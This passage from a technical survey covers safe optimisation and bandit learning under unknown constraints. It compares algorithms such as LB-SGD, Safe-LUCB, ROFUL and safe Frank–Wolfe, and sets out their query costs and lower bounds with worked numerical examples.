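These rules are very cautious. In the example, μ and L are both 2, so each reduction is one sixteenth of the slack. The first reduction lowers the price from 4 to 3.95 and moves the target only from 0.400 to 0.404, although the ball has a radius of 0.42. The learner needs about 130 reductions to bring f within 0.01 of its best safe value.

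The method tolerates noise better than LB-SGD because its slack estimate only has to be accurate to within about an eighth of the slack. When the slack halves, the learner needs four times as many measurements of it, compared with sixteen times as many for LB-SGD.

Usmanova and Levy prove that all iterates, including the intermediate ones, are safe with high probability. They assume that the learner can measure noisy gradients directly. A learner that sees only function values also has to query points around each iterate, and those queries need an extra safety margin. To handle several constraints, they replace the constraints with a smoothed version of the smallest slack. This makes the method slower, and its advantage over LB-SGD then remains only for concave problems.

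The tests were small, and Usmanova and Levy call them illustrative. On a problem with two inputs, the new method was clearly better and steadier than LB-SGD when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, but it had no clear advantage at 0.01.

### Optimising over a local safe region

A learner can also use its measurements to construct a whole region of safe points around the iterate and then pick the best point in it. *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* does this for convex problems with exact measurements. At the iterate x_k, the learner estimates each constraint's gradient ĝᵢ from one extra query along each coordinate. It then accepts every x for which

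qᵢ(x_k) + ĝᵢ·(x − x_k) − 2Mᵢ‖x − x_k‖² ≥ 0 for all i.

The factor 2M is four times the usual M/2, and the increase covers the error in the estimated gradient. Each constraint defines a ball, and the learner maximises f minus a small penalty on the distance moved, over the overlap of these balls. This is a quadratic program, for which fast solvers exist.

The quadratic region uses the sign of the slope, so it doesn't penalise moves away from the boundary. The paper gives an example with q(x) = 0.75 + x − x² and an iterate at 1.49, just inside the boundary at 1.5. The Lipschitz argument certifies the interval from 1.4836 to 1.4964. The quadratic region runs from 1.1502 to 1.4998, so it extends about fifty times as far inwards from the iterate.

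The queries that estimate the gradient can be unsafe, however. If ℓ is the smallest slack divided by L, the Lipschitz argument certifies queries up to a distance ℓ. The paper allows a distance of 2ℓ/√d, which is larger than ℓ when there are fewer than four inputs. In the example, this formula permits an unsafe query at about 1.503. A later method by Guo and colleagues avoids the problem by using a distance of at most ℓ/√d.

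None of the methods violated a constraint in the 2022 paper's test with two inputs and three constraints. An earlier log-barrier method led for the first 1.5 seconds because its updates take little computation, but it slowed down near the boundary and the quadratic method overtook it. In a second test, the learner chose six control inputs for a simulated system with an unknown disturbance. Starting from a safe sequence, it reduced the objective from 6.81 to 5.96 in 57 seconds, matching the value found by a standard solver that was given the disturbance. A plan computed without the disturbance had a predicted objective of 5.78 but broke the constraints.

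#### Linear programs for problems with many constraints

Every quadratic program includes all the constraints, which is slow when there are hundreds. Guo and colleagues use a linear program to choose only the direction of the step. Among directions v with |v₁| + … + |v_d| ≤ 1, the learner picks the one along which f rises fastest, subject to

∇qᵢ(x)·v ≥ 2ε for every constraint with a slack of at most 2ε.

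The program uses estimated gradients in place of the true ones. Its condition requires the step to increase every slack that is already small, and it leaves out all other constraints. If f rises fast enough along v, the learner takes either the longest step inside the quadratic region or a preset step of ε/(4(M + L)), whichever gives the higher value of f. Otherwise, the learner halves ε, which lets it approach the boundary more closely.

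Guo and colleagues tested this on a simulated electricity network with 30 nodes, where the learner had to reduce generation costs by adjusting 11 inputs under 158 constraints. No linear program contained more than two of these. The first 60 programs took 5.6 seconds, compared with 72 seconds for the quadratic method. They also tested LB-SGD and extremum seeking, which estimates slopes by varying the inputs in small sine waves. All four methods kept every iterate safe and came close to the best cost of 800.14, but LB-SGD and extremum seeking needed more queries.

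The quadratic method got close to the boundary early, when its cost was still 805.27. Its smallest slack first fell below 0.005 there, and its steps then became short. The linear-program method had already reached a cost of 801.77 at the same point.

As in the 2022 paper, the safety proof assumes exact measurements. In the example above, the quadratic region ends 0.0002 from the boundary, so even a small error in the measured slack could cause the region to include an unsafe point. The convergence proof shows that some iterates approach an exact KKT point, but does not bound the number of queries needed.

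### Approximate feasibility through feedback

Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Constrained Optimization from a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization*, treat the constraint values as outputs of a system and the multipliers as its controls. Feedback linearisation, a technique from control engineering, chooses the controls to cancel a system's nonlinear behaviour, leaving a linear system that is easy to steer.

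With one constraint, the learner uses random directions to form estimates g_f and g_q of the gradients of f and q. It then moves from x to x + h(g_f + λg_q), where h is the step size. It chooses λ so that, to first order, q falls by at most a fraction hk of its current value, where k is a constant the user sets. If q is already negative, the same rule makes it rise towards zero.

To calculate λ, the learner measures how fast q changes along g_f and g_q, using two queries on either side of the iterate along each direction. Suppose q = 0.2, k = 1, and q changes at a rate of −3 along g_f and 4 along g_q. Then λ = 0.7 gives a total rate of −3 + 2.8 = −0.2. With h = 0.1, q falls by about 0.02. The calculation works even if g_f and g_q are poor estimates of the true gradients.

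"To first order" is where hard safety is lost. The calculation ignores the curvature of q, and no step limit makes up for it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation after t steps is at most

(1 − hk)ᵗ × (initial violation) + C₁h/k + C₂r²/k,

where r is the distance of the queries that measure the rates, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is zero for a safe starting point, but the other two remain. The guarantee also covers only the iterates, not the queries around them. It assumes exact function values, and the only noise it allows for comes from the random directions.

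In return, the method can start from an unsafe point. It also handles equality constraints, such as a fixed total power, which leave the other methods no slack to use. The number of random directions it needs grows mainly with the number of constraints and only logarithmically with the number of inputs, but the constants in the proof are large. With one constraint, 100 inputs, 1,000 iterations and a failure probability of 1%, the most favourable case requires about 680 directions, or 1,360 queries, per iteration. Measuring on both sides of the iterate along every coordinate would take 200 queries.

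Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a problem with 100 inputs and one equality constraint, and on a simulated heating controller with a limit on average overheating. Its constraint violations were smaller than those of the other methods, at a similar cost. A variant that recalculates the direction halfway through each step reduced the violations further but needed twice as many queries.

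## Why are linear constraints easier?

With a general smooth constraint, a learner can certify only points near its measurements, so it has to approach a distant solution step by step. If the constraint is linear, measurements near one safe point determine it everywhere. Place the origin at a safe input with known slack b. Then

q(x) = b − a·x,

where a is a list of d unknown coefficients, which d noise-free queries in different directions are enough to determine. Several linear constraints together still enclose a convex region, so they cannot split the safe inputs into separate pieces that the learner can't reach.

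### Certifying distant points from nearby measurements

With noise, the learner can estimate a only to within some error. It therefore keeps a confidence set of coefficients that fit the data, and certifies an input only if it would be safe under all of them.

Suppose there are two inputs, b = 1 and the true coefficients are (0.3, 0.4). At first the learner knows only that a has length at most 1, which certifies a disc of radius 1. It then queries points 0.5 from the origin along each axis, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. After 24 queries per axis, its 95% confidence set is a disc of radius e = 0.1 around the estimate â, and an input passes if

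â·x + e‖x‖ ≤ 1.

The table shows how far the certified set reaches if the estimate happens to be exactly right.

| Direction from the origin | True boundary | Certified at the start | After 48 queries | After 1,200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the boundary | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.92 |
| Along the first axis | 3.33 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.13 |
| Parallel to the boundary | none | 1 | 10 | 50 |
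| Directly away from it | none | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The learner never queried a point more than 0.5 from the origin. If its slack had allowed queries only 0.05 away, it would have needed a hundred times as many queries, because the same noise would cause ten times as much error in the estimated slope.

In general, let V = λI + Σ xₜxₜᵀ, where the sum runs over all queries so far and λ is a small positive constant. The test becomes

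b − â·x − βs(x) ≥ 0, with s(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

This test has the same form as the Gaussian-process test. The uncertainty s(x) grows in proportion to the distance from the origin and shrinks fastest in directions the learner has often queried. The confidence multiplier β grows roughly like √d.

The certified region must allow for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients. Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) show this for a square safe region in *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*. After 10,000 exploratory queries around a safe point, the region drawn from the best estimate of the coefficients extended beyond the square in places, whereas the certified region lay inside it.

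The certificate also depends on the constraint being linear. With one input, suppose q(x) = 1 − 0.5x − 0.05x². Queries at −0.5 and 0.5 still give an estimated coefficient of 0.5, because the curvature lowers both values by the same 0.0125. A learner that assumes this estimate is accurate to within 0.02 certifies inputs up to 1.92, but the true boundary is at 1.71.

### Safe-LUCB and the safety gap

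In a linear bandit problem, the objective is linear too, f(x) = θ·x with θ unknown. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study a version in which safety depends on the same θ through the slack q(x) = c − θ·(Bx), where the matrix B and the limit c are known. The learner measures only rewards and infers the slack from them. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has the same two phases as SGP-UCB, which they published a year later. For the first T′ rounds, it queries random points from a small region that is safe for every θ of permitted length. After that, it queries the certified point with the highest possible reward over all θ in the current confidence set.

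The second phase is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. Without a safety constraint, optimism alone keeps regret low. The upper bound on the chosen action's reward is at least as high as the best action's true reward, so regret in a round is large only if the learner is still very uncertain about the chosen action's reward. This argument fails if the best safe action x* is not yet certified as safe, because the learner can't choose it.

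The safety gap is the slack at the best safe action, Δ = q(x*). If Δ is positive, the learner can certify x* once its error there is small enough. This takes a number of exploratory queries that is proportional to 1/Δ² and grows logarithmically with the total number of rounds T. From then on the usual argument applies, and regret is of order √T. The learner must know Δ, or a lower bound on it, to decide when to stop exploring.

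If Δ = 0, the best action lies exactly on the unknown boundary and no finite amount of data certifies it. After T′ exploratory queries, the uncertified strip inside the boundary has a width of order 1/√T′, and the learner loses about that much per round. Ignoring constants, the total is

T′ + T/√T′,

which is of order T^(2/3) when T′ = T^(2/3). For a million rounds, each term is then 10,000, whereas √T is 1,000. The same bound applies when the learner doesn't know Δ.

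A positive gap is less common than it may sound. A linear objective always has a best point on the boundary of the feasible region, so if the safety constraint has slack there, some other, known constraint must be binding. The safety constraint then does not affect the final answer. Amani and colleagues also propose estimating the gap Δ during the exploration phase and ending that phase early if Δ is clearly positive. This worked well in a simulation with a positive gap, but they give no separate regret bound for it.

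The gap is always positive when safety means keeping expected reward above a threshold lower than a known baseline's reward, because the best action is at least as good as the baseline. *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) imposes this constraint on every action. Its algorithm explores by mixing a safe action with a random one, and plays the action that looks best whenever the lower bound on that action's reward passes the threshold. The expected regret is at most of order √T ln T. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) extends this kind of constraint to a network of N learners. Cooperation reduces regret by a factor of √N, and the constraint adds only lower-order terms.

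### Scaling back an optimistic action

A learner that chooses only among certified actions can get stuck, as Safe-UCB did. Suppose a doctor can give drug A or drug B, but not both, and each unit of either drug brings a known benefit of 1. The learner has certified doses of A up to 1.8, which is A's true limit. For B, the coefficient a is between 0.4 and 0.6, so doses up to 1.67 are certified and doses up to 2.5 might be safe. B's true limit is 2. A learner that always picks the best certified dose will keep giving 1.8 of A and never learn more about B.

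*Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2023) introduces ROFUL, an algorithm that avoids this without an exploration phase. ROFUL first picks the most promising action x̃ from the optimistic set, which contains every action that might be safe. It then shrinks x̃ towards the origin until the result passes the safety test. In the example, it picks 2.5 of B and gives two thirds of that, 1.67. The patient gains slightly less than from A in this round, but the measurement narrows the interval for B. Once the interval is 0.48 to 0.52, the certified dose is 1.92. If B's limit had turned out to be lower than A's, the learner would have gone back to A.

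The proof rests on one inequality. Let x = ρx̃ be the action that the learner actually plays. Since x̃ might be safe, â·x̃ is at most b + βs(x̃), and since ρ is the largest fraction that passes the test,

1 − ρ ≤ 2βs(x)/b.

The learner therefore gives up a large share of x̃ only when it is very uncertain about the action it plays, and playing that action reduces the uncertainty. Over T rounds, the values of s(x) add up to at most about √(dT). Because β adds another factor of √d, regret is of order d√T/b, whether or not there is a safety gap.

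Earlier methods reached √T by a related route. They choose only certified actions but widen the confidence bounds on reward by a fixed factor. The best action may not be certified, but some mixture of it and the known safe action is. If the bounds are wide enough, the mixture looks at least as good as the best action itself, so optimism works again. In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (2024), Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett prove a regret bound of order

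(1 + (1 − r₀)/b) d√T,

where r₀ is the safe action's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and b is again its slack. With r₀ = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 3 for a slack of 0.25 and 11 for a slack of 0.05. (They call b the safety gap, although it is the slack at the starting action and not at the best one.) Moradipari and colleagues had already proved a bound of order d^(3/2)√T for Thompson sampling, which draws a random θ that fits the data and plays the certified action that is best for it.

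These methods require the known safe action to have positive slack and the set of available actions to be star-convex around it, meaning that the set contains the whole line segment from the safe action to any other action. Moradipari and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the set is convex, with the safe action at the origin, and contains a small ball around it. A dose or a motor current can usually be scaled back towards a safe value, but a choice between two surgical procedures can't be.

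For discrete options, Pacchiano and colleagues require the constraint to hold only on average over the learner's random choice. The learner can then randomise between options instead of blending them, for example by playing a risky option with probability 0.2 and the safe one otherwise. This is not hard safety, since the risky option may still cause harm when it is played.

The learner doesn't need to know the safe action's slack in advance. In a quantum version of the problem, the algorithm in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) repeats the safe action until the lower bound on its slack is at least three times the remaining uncertainty at that action. It starts scaling back optimistic actions only after that.

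### Safe Frank–Wolfe methods

The Frank–Wolfe method maximises a smooth concave objective over a region with linear limits. At the iterate xₜ, it finds the point s of the region where ∇f(xₜ)·s is highest, which is a linear program, and moves part of the way towards s. Usmanova, Krause and Kamgarpour (2019), in *Safe Convex Learning under Uncertain Constraints*, adapt it to unknown limits. Each iteration has four steps:

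1. Measure the constraints at points a small distance ω on either side of the iterate along each coordinate.
2. Fit all the coefficients to all measurements so far, which gives an estimated region.
3. Solve the linear program over the estimated region to find a target s.
4. Move the fraction 1/(t + 2) of the way to s.

The target may be unsafe, but the learner never queries it. If the estimated limits were exact, the first step would use at most half of the slack, the next at most a third of what remained, and so on, leaving at least a tenth of the original slack after nine steps. The estimation error must therefore shrink as fast as the slack might, so the total number of measurements after t steps grows roughly as t².

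The method needs about 1/ε iterations and d³/ε² constraint measurements, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of the best value. It assumes exact gradients of f, but noisy gradients would affect its progress without making it less safe. The constants are large, so the theoretical rule requires about 4 million measurements over 15 iterations in the paper's test problem with ten inputs. A practical variant, which measures only until the next iterate passes the safety test, needed far fewer.

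Usmanova and colleagues also compared safe Frank–Wolfe with a learner that took all its measurements around the starting point and then optimised over the resulting certified region. With the same number of measurements, safe Frank–Wolfe came closer to the optimum. Its measurements followed the iterate across the region, and widely spaced points determine a slope much more precisely than points close together.

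*Safe Learning under Uncertain Objectives and Constraints* (Fereydounian, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to non-concave objectives, where the goal is to find an approximate stationary point. The number of gradient evaluations matches the best known rates for problems with known constraints, but the method also needs constraint measurements. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

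| Objective | Gradients | Gradient evaluations | Constraint measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | exact | 1/ε | d²/ε² |
| Concave | noisy | 1/ε² | d²/ε⁴ |
| Non-concave | exact | 1/ε² | d²/ε² |
| Non-concave | noisy | 1/ε³ | d²/ε⁴ |

For concave objectives with noisy gradients, the 2019 method needs 1/ε³ gradients but only d³/ε² constraint measurements. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1, the newer method needs a tenth as many gradients but 10 times as many constraint measurements, so it is the better choice only if obtaining gradients takes most of the effort.

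The safety claim in the first row also has a problem. The theorem there sets the step size to 2/(t + 2), which equals 1 at t = 0, so the learner's first step would take it all the way to a corner of its estimated region. With noisy measurements, that corner can easily lie outside the true region.

In both papers, the guarantee covers the iterates but not every query. The iterates approach the boundary while the measurement distance ω stays fixed, so some measurements may fall slightly outside the safe region. Usmanova and colleagues note that a learner can prevent this by tightening each constraint in advance by at least ω times a bound on the length of that constraint's coefficient vector. The learner then stops slightly short of the true optimum.

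### Objectives that change from round to round

In online convex optimisation, the objective may change arbitrarily in each round, and the learner sees the new objective, or at least its gradient, only after acting. The learner therefore needs no extra queries to estimate the gradient, but it still has to learn the constraints.

Chaudhary and Kalathil's algorithm first takes random steps around a known safe action for T^(2/3) rounds, keeping them short enough to stay within that action's slack. It then computes a certified region once, and for the remaining rounds it follows the gradient and projects back onto that region. Regret is of order T^(2/3), for the same reason as in Safe-LUCB. In a test with a million rounds and a linear objective, regret settled at about 20 T^(2/3), an average of 0.2 per round.

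Scaling back removes the exploration phase here too. *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints* (Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, 2024) presents OSOCO. This algorithm runs an ordinary online optimiser on the optimistic set and scales each choice back into the certified set, which reduces regret to order d√T.

The optimistic set changes as data arrive, so OSOCO updates it only when the determinant of V has doubled, which happens at most about 2d ln T times. The set is also not convex, which makes optimising over it slow. A faster version covers a slightly larger set with 2d convex pieces and runs a gradient method on each. In each round it picks a piece at random, favouring those that have done well. The faster version has a higher regret bound, of order d^(3/2)√T.

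In simulations with 30 trials, a method that tolerates violations had the lowest regret but broke the constraints substantially. OSOCO had the second-lowest regret, ahead of the explore-first method, and never violated a fixed constraint.

### Which other constraints allow the same trick?

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) generalises the idea to any known family of candidate constraint functions. The learner discards candidates that don't fit the data. An ordinary optimiser proposes an action that is safe under at least one remaining candidate, and a conversion rule replaces it with an action that is safe under all of them. For linear constraints, the rule scales the proposed action back.

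Regret stays low if the reward lost in the conversion is at most a constant κ times the uncertainty about q at the action played, and if the total uncertainty over all rounds grows slowly. The inequality for ROFUL meets the first condition with κ proportional to 1/b. The second condition depends on the family's eluder dimension, which measures how long a learner can keep finding inputs whose values its earlier measurements do not predict. For linear functions, this dimension is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. When the objective and constraints are linear, the resulting regret is of order d√T/b.

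A small eluder dimension is not enough by itself. If the only known safe action is the origin and its slack is zero, a measurement there returns zero whatever the coefficients are, so the learner can never certify another action. More generally, suppose a learner knows q perfectly throughout its certified set, still can't certify any other action, and loses at least c per round compared with the best safe action. Sridharan and Yoo prove that every safe learner then has regret of at least cT. A SafeOpt learner is in this position when an unsafe gap separates it from a second safe region.

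Scaling back also works when q is an increasing function of a linear one, such as a response that levels off at high doses, but the bound worsens if the increasing function's slope varies widely. For most other families, Sridharan and Yoo show only that a suitable algorithm exists and leave practical versions to future work.

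## What does safety cost in samples and in final performance?

Even if all its certificates are correct, a safe learner usually does worse than one that is allowed to cross the safety boundary. It stops short of the boundary, which gives up some of the objective, and it needs extra queries to find out how much slack it has. It may also never reach a better safe region that lies beyond an unsafe gap. More queries let the learner work with a smaller margin, but they don't help it reach a region cut off in this way.

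### The price of a margin

The learner may be required to keep a slack of at least m in the constraint. (In this section, m is the margin, not the number of constraints.) For small m, this worsens the objective by about λm, where λ is the constraint's multiplier at the best safe point x\*.

If f and q are concave, x\* maximises f(x) + λq(x) over all inputs, and λq(x\*) = 0. Every x with a slack of at least m therefore satisfies

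f(x) + λm ≤ f(x) + λq(x) ≤ f(x\*),

so the loss is at least λm. For small m it is only slightly more. In the earlier example with f(x) = −(x − 2)² and q(x) = 1 − x², the multiplier is 1. A margin of 0.1 moves the solution from 1 to 0.949 and lowers f by 0.105.

The multiplier λ is the rate at which performance falls as the safety margin grows. If a reactor yields 3 more kilograms per batch for each degree closer to its temperature limit, a margin of 2 degrees reduces every batch by 6 kilograms. If the best point already has slack, λ is zero and a small enough margin does not reduce performance.

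The safe starting point x₀ gives an upper limit on the performance lost by keeping a margin m. For concave functions, moving from x\* towards x₀ by the fraction m/q(x₀) of the distance gives a slack of at least m and loses at most the same fraction of the improvement f(x\*) − f(x₀). A margin of 5% of the starting slack q(x₀) thus loses at most 5% of the possible improvement. Usmanova and Levy use the same ratio, (f(x\*) − f(x₀))/q(x₀), as an upper bound on λ.

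A logarithmic barrier sets the margin automatically. To maximise x subject to 1 − x ≥ 0, a barrier method maximises x + η ln(1 − x). The slope of this function is 1 − η/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1 − η, so the learner loses η relative to the true optimum at x = 1. Here the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ, the rate at which the optimal value rises as the constraint is relaxed, is 1. If λ were 10, the slack at the solution would be about η/10 and the loss would still be about η.

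With several constraints and concave functions, the loss at the barrier's exact maximum is at most η per constraint. However, Usmanova and colleagues' convergence theorem for LB-SGD guarantees only that the barrier objective comes within η of its maximum. In the example, a point with a slack of 3.1η meets that condition, so the loss can be three times as large. Their general bound is looser still, allowing a loss of 0.073 for one constraint when η = 0.01 and all other constants equal 1.

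The loss is proportional to the margin m only if the slack changes at a steady rate near the boundary. If q(x) = (1 − x)³, the slack flattens out as x approaches 1, so a margin of 0.001 keeps the learner at x = 0.9 and it loses 0.1, a hundred times the margin. The convergence proof for LB-SGD excludes such cases by assuming the slack has a minimum slope near the boundary.

### The price of measuring a small slack

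A smaller margin needs more precise measurements. The average of n measurements with noise σ has a standard error of σ/√n. To certify a slack of m at two standard errors, the learner needs 2σ/√n ≤ m, or

n ≥ (2σ/m)².

With σ = 1, a margin of 0.1 takes 400 measurements and a margin of 0.01 takes 40,000. A point with a true slack of exactly m still passes the test only half the time, because the measured average is as likely to be too low as too high. With four times as many measurements, it passes about 98% of the time.

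A learner that measures first and then keeps a fixed margin faces the same trade-off as Safe-LUCB with a safety gap of zero. With σ = λ = 1 and a loss of 1 per measurement, a margin of 0.02 minimises the total loss over a million rounds, which is then 30,000.

A learner that keeps measuring while it works can do better. If every past measurement still helps to locate the current boundary, the margin after t rounds can be about 2/√t, and the total loss over a million rounds is only about 4,000. This is roughly what happens with linear constraints, where the loss due to safety can nearly vanish. With a general smooth constraint, old measurements are less informative about the slack at a new point, so the learner has to repeat much of the measuring.

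### How the number of queries grows with accuracy

To come within ε of the best safe value, the learner needs a margin of at most about ε/λ. Certifying one such point takes about (2σλ/ε)² measurements. The table, which ignores constants and logarithmic factors, shows that the bounds for general constraints grow much faster than 1/ε².

The results for known constraints come from the comparison by Usmanova and colleagues. They include methods by Bach and Perchet (2016) and Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018), and lower bounds by Shamir (2013) and Arjevani and colleagues (2019).

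| Method or limit | Constraints | Feedback | Strongly convex | Convex | Non-convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach and Perchet | known | noisy values | d²/ε² | d²/ε³ | – |
| Shamir's lower bound | known | noisy values | – | d²/ε² | – |
| Balasubramanian and Ghadimi | known | pairs of values with the same noise | – | – | d/ε⁴ |
| Arjevani and colleagues' lower bound | none | noisy gradients | – | – | 1/ε⁴ |
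| LB-SGD | unknown | noisy values | d²/ε⁵ | d²/ε⁶ | d²/ε⁷ |
| LB-SGD | unknown | noisy values and gradients | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁷ |
| Safe primal-dual, one constraint | unknown | noisy values and gradients | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ |
| Safe primal-dual, several constraints | unknown | noisy values and gradients | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁷ |
| SafeOpt | unknown | noisy values | – | – | γ/ε² |

For convex problems with noisy values, LB-SGD's bound on the number of queries is larger by a factor of 1/ε³ than Bach and Perchet's, which assumes the constraints are known. This factor is 1,000 for ε = 0.1 and a million for ε = 0.01. Halving ε multiplies Bach and Perchet's bound by 8 and LB-SGD's by 64.

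Other rows are harder to compare. A noisy gradient contains d numbers, and a learner that has to estimate it from noisy values needs about d² times as many measurements, or 100 times as many for ten inputs. Two values with the same noise are also much more useful than two separate measurements, because the noise cancels when the learner subtracts them. In the non-convex column, ε measures how closely a solution satisfies the KKT conditions for LB-SGD and the primal-dual method, but for SafeOpt it is the distance from the best reachable value. The limit on the information from SafeOpt's measurements, γ, can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so SafeOpt can need many more samples than its apparently mild dependence on ε suggests.

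*Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints* (2026) proves that, for non-convex problems with noisy gradients, the number of queries grows no faster with known constraints than without constraints. Methods that don't guarantee safety can also have slow rates. One method in *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (2025) has a bound of d/ε⁶, although it may violate its black-box constraints along the way.

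#### Where LB-SGD's seventh power comes from

For non-convex problems, LB-SGD needs about 1/ε³ steps, with about 1/ε⁴ measurements in each. The barrier weight η equals the target accuracy ε.

The number of steps depends on how much each step raises the barrier objective B. The slack can shrink to the order of η, so the learner may have to multiply the estimated gradient of B by a factor as small as a constant times η. Until the learner reaches its target, the estimated gradient has a length of at least 3η/4. A step raises B by roughly the multiplying factor times the squared gradient length, which is of order η³. Since B can rise only by a fixed total amount, the learner needs at most about 1/η³ steps.

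Each step takes about 1/η⁴ measurements because a small slack magnifies the noise. With about 1/η³ steps, the total is about 1/η⁷ measurements. For convex problems, about 1/η² steps are enough, so the total falls to about 1/η⁶.

These bounds also have large constants. With one constraint, η = 0.1 and every problem constant equal to 1, the bound is about 53 million steps, not counting the measurements within each step. The table gives worst-case bounds, and the practical version used far fewer queries in the tests.

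#### Why the primal-dual method needs fewer queries

At a slack of α, the primal-dual method of Usmanova and Levy needs about 1/α² measurements, compared with 1/α⁴ for LB-SGD. In the strongly convex case, the slack halves after a roughly constant number of reductions in the dual variable. Each halving takes four times as many measurements as the one before, so the last one accounts for about three quarters of the total. The method therefore takes its most measurement-intensive steps, those nearest the boundary, only at the end of the run, and the total grows like 1/ε². LB-SGD's proof, in contrast, has to allow for the smallest slack at every step.

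### How much of this cost is unavoidable?

The number of measurements must grow as 1/ε² when the constraint is unknown and its measurements are noisy. For example, let f(x) = x and σ = 1, and suppose that q(x) is either 1 − x or 0.98 − x. To return a safe point within 0.01 of the best value, the learner must choose x of at least 0.99 in the first case and at most 0.98 in the second. It therefore has to distinguish two constraints whose values differ by only 0.02 at every input. By a standard statistical argument, being right with 95% probability in both cases takes at least 13,000 measurements. Gradients of q do not help because both constraints have the same slope.

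The argument also works for a strongly concave objective, so the primal-dual method's rate of 1/ε² is the best possible for such problems with one constraint, apart from logarithmic factors.

The example required only the final answer to be safe, not the queries. This part of the cost comes from not knowing the boundary, so a learner free to test unsafe inputs would incur it too.

#### Finding the best drug at a safe dose

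*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) proves a lower bound for a problem with several drugs. In each trial, the learner chooses a drug i and a dose a, and receives noisy measurements of the benefit, aθᵢ, and the side effects, aμᵢ. The side effects must stay below a known limit. The learner must find the drug with the greatest benefit at its highest safe dose, in as few trials as possible.

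Let λᵢ = θᵢ/μᵢ, the benefit gained per unit of side effects. This is the multiplier of the safety constraint for drug i. Let Δᵢ be the difference between the best drug's greatest safe benefit and that of drug i. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there is no other limit on the dose, the expected number of trials is at least

(2/3) ln(1/(2.4δ)) × Σ (1 + λ\*² + λᵢ²)/Δᵢ²,

where λ\* belongs to the best drug, δ is the permitted probability of a wrong answer, and the sum covers all the other drugs.

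Without the terms λ\*² and λᵢ², this bound has the usual form for choosing the best of several options. The extra terms reflect the measurements needed to locate the safe doses. An error of 0.1 in the measured side effects becomes an error of 0.1λᵢ in the estimated benefit at the highest safe dose, so a larger λᵢ requires more precise measurements.

If two drugs have multipliers of 2 and 1.5 and the limit on side effects is 1, their greatest safe benefits are 2 and 1.5, and Δ is 0.5. For δ = 5%, the bound is 41 trials, compared with 5.7 without the extra terms.

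Wang and colleagues prove the bound for a learner that may use any safe dose from the start. A real safe learner starts with low doses and must certify higher ones before using them, but their algorithm still matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and terms that do not depend on Δᵢ. So when two drugs are almost equally good, nearly all the extra trials go into locating the limits, and raising the dose gradually adds relatively few. The terms that do not depend on Δᵢ can still matter in small trials, because one of them grows as the inverse eighth power of the safety limit.

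This close match holds only if benefit and side effects are proportional to the dose. For other increasing dose-response curves, Wang and colleagues allow the learner to exceed the limit slightly, and they do not prove a matching lower bound.

#### When the boundary matters less

A learner does not always have to locate the safety boundary precisely for every option. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem in which queries may be unsafe but the final choice must be safe to within a tolerance. In one example, one option is almost as good as the best safe one but clearly unsafe, and another is only just unsafe but clearly worse. The learner can reject the first for its risk and the second for its poor value, both with few queries. Measuring a small slack takes many queries, but the learner needs to do so only for options that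 could still be the best.

Safe exploration can require more samples if the most informative queries are unsafe. In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) tested this with four options in three dimensions. One option was particularly useful for comparing the two best, but it was safe only up to half strength. At half strength, the signal is half as large, so the learner needs four times as many measurements for the same precision.

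Over ten runs, the safe algorithm took 4,254 steps on average and made no unsafe queries. The ordinary algorithm took 1,915 steps, and 93.5% of its queries were unsafe. Shang and colleagues prove an upper bound with an extra term for an initial exploration phase, but no lower bound. The experiment therefore shows how many extra steps this algorithm took to stay safe, and a better safe algorithm might need fewer.

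#### The cost of starting with little slack

The slack at the starting point can also impose an unavoidable cost. For linear rewards and constraints, Pacchiano and colleagues prove that in the worst case regret is at least of order

max(d√T, (1 − r₀)/b²),

where r₀ is the known safe action's reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and b is its slack. With r₀ = 0.5 and constants ignored, the second term is 8 for a slack of 0.25 and 200 for a slack of 0.05.

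A small slack permits only small departures from the safe action at first. A departure of size b has an effect of order b, so the learner needs about 1/b² measurements to distinguish it from the noise. While taking these measurements, the learner loses up to 1 − r₀ per round.

This term does not grow with the number of rounds, so it matters most in short runs. But in the algorithm's upper bound, the factor (1 − r₀)/b multiplies d√T. The two bounds do not match, and the effect of a small starting slack over a long run is still unknown.

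### Lower bounds for other safety requirements

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proves nearly matching upper and lower bounds for a problem in which only the final policy has to be safe. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state of a system, and it is safe here if the probability of a high total cost stays below a limit. The learner can sample any action in any state from a simulator.

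The learner's policy must satisfy the limit exactly, but its reward only has to come within ε of the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. If the discount factor is 0.9, so that each step counts 10% less than the one before, the number of samples for each pair of state and action is of order

1,000/ε² + 10/ρ².

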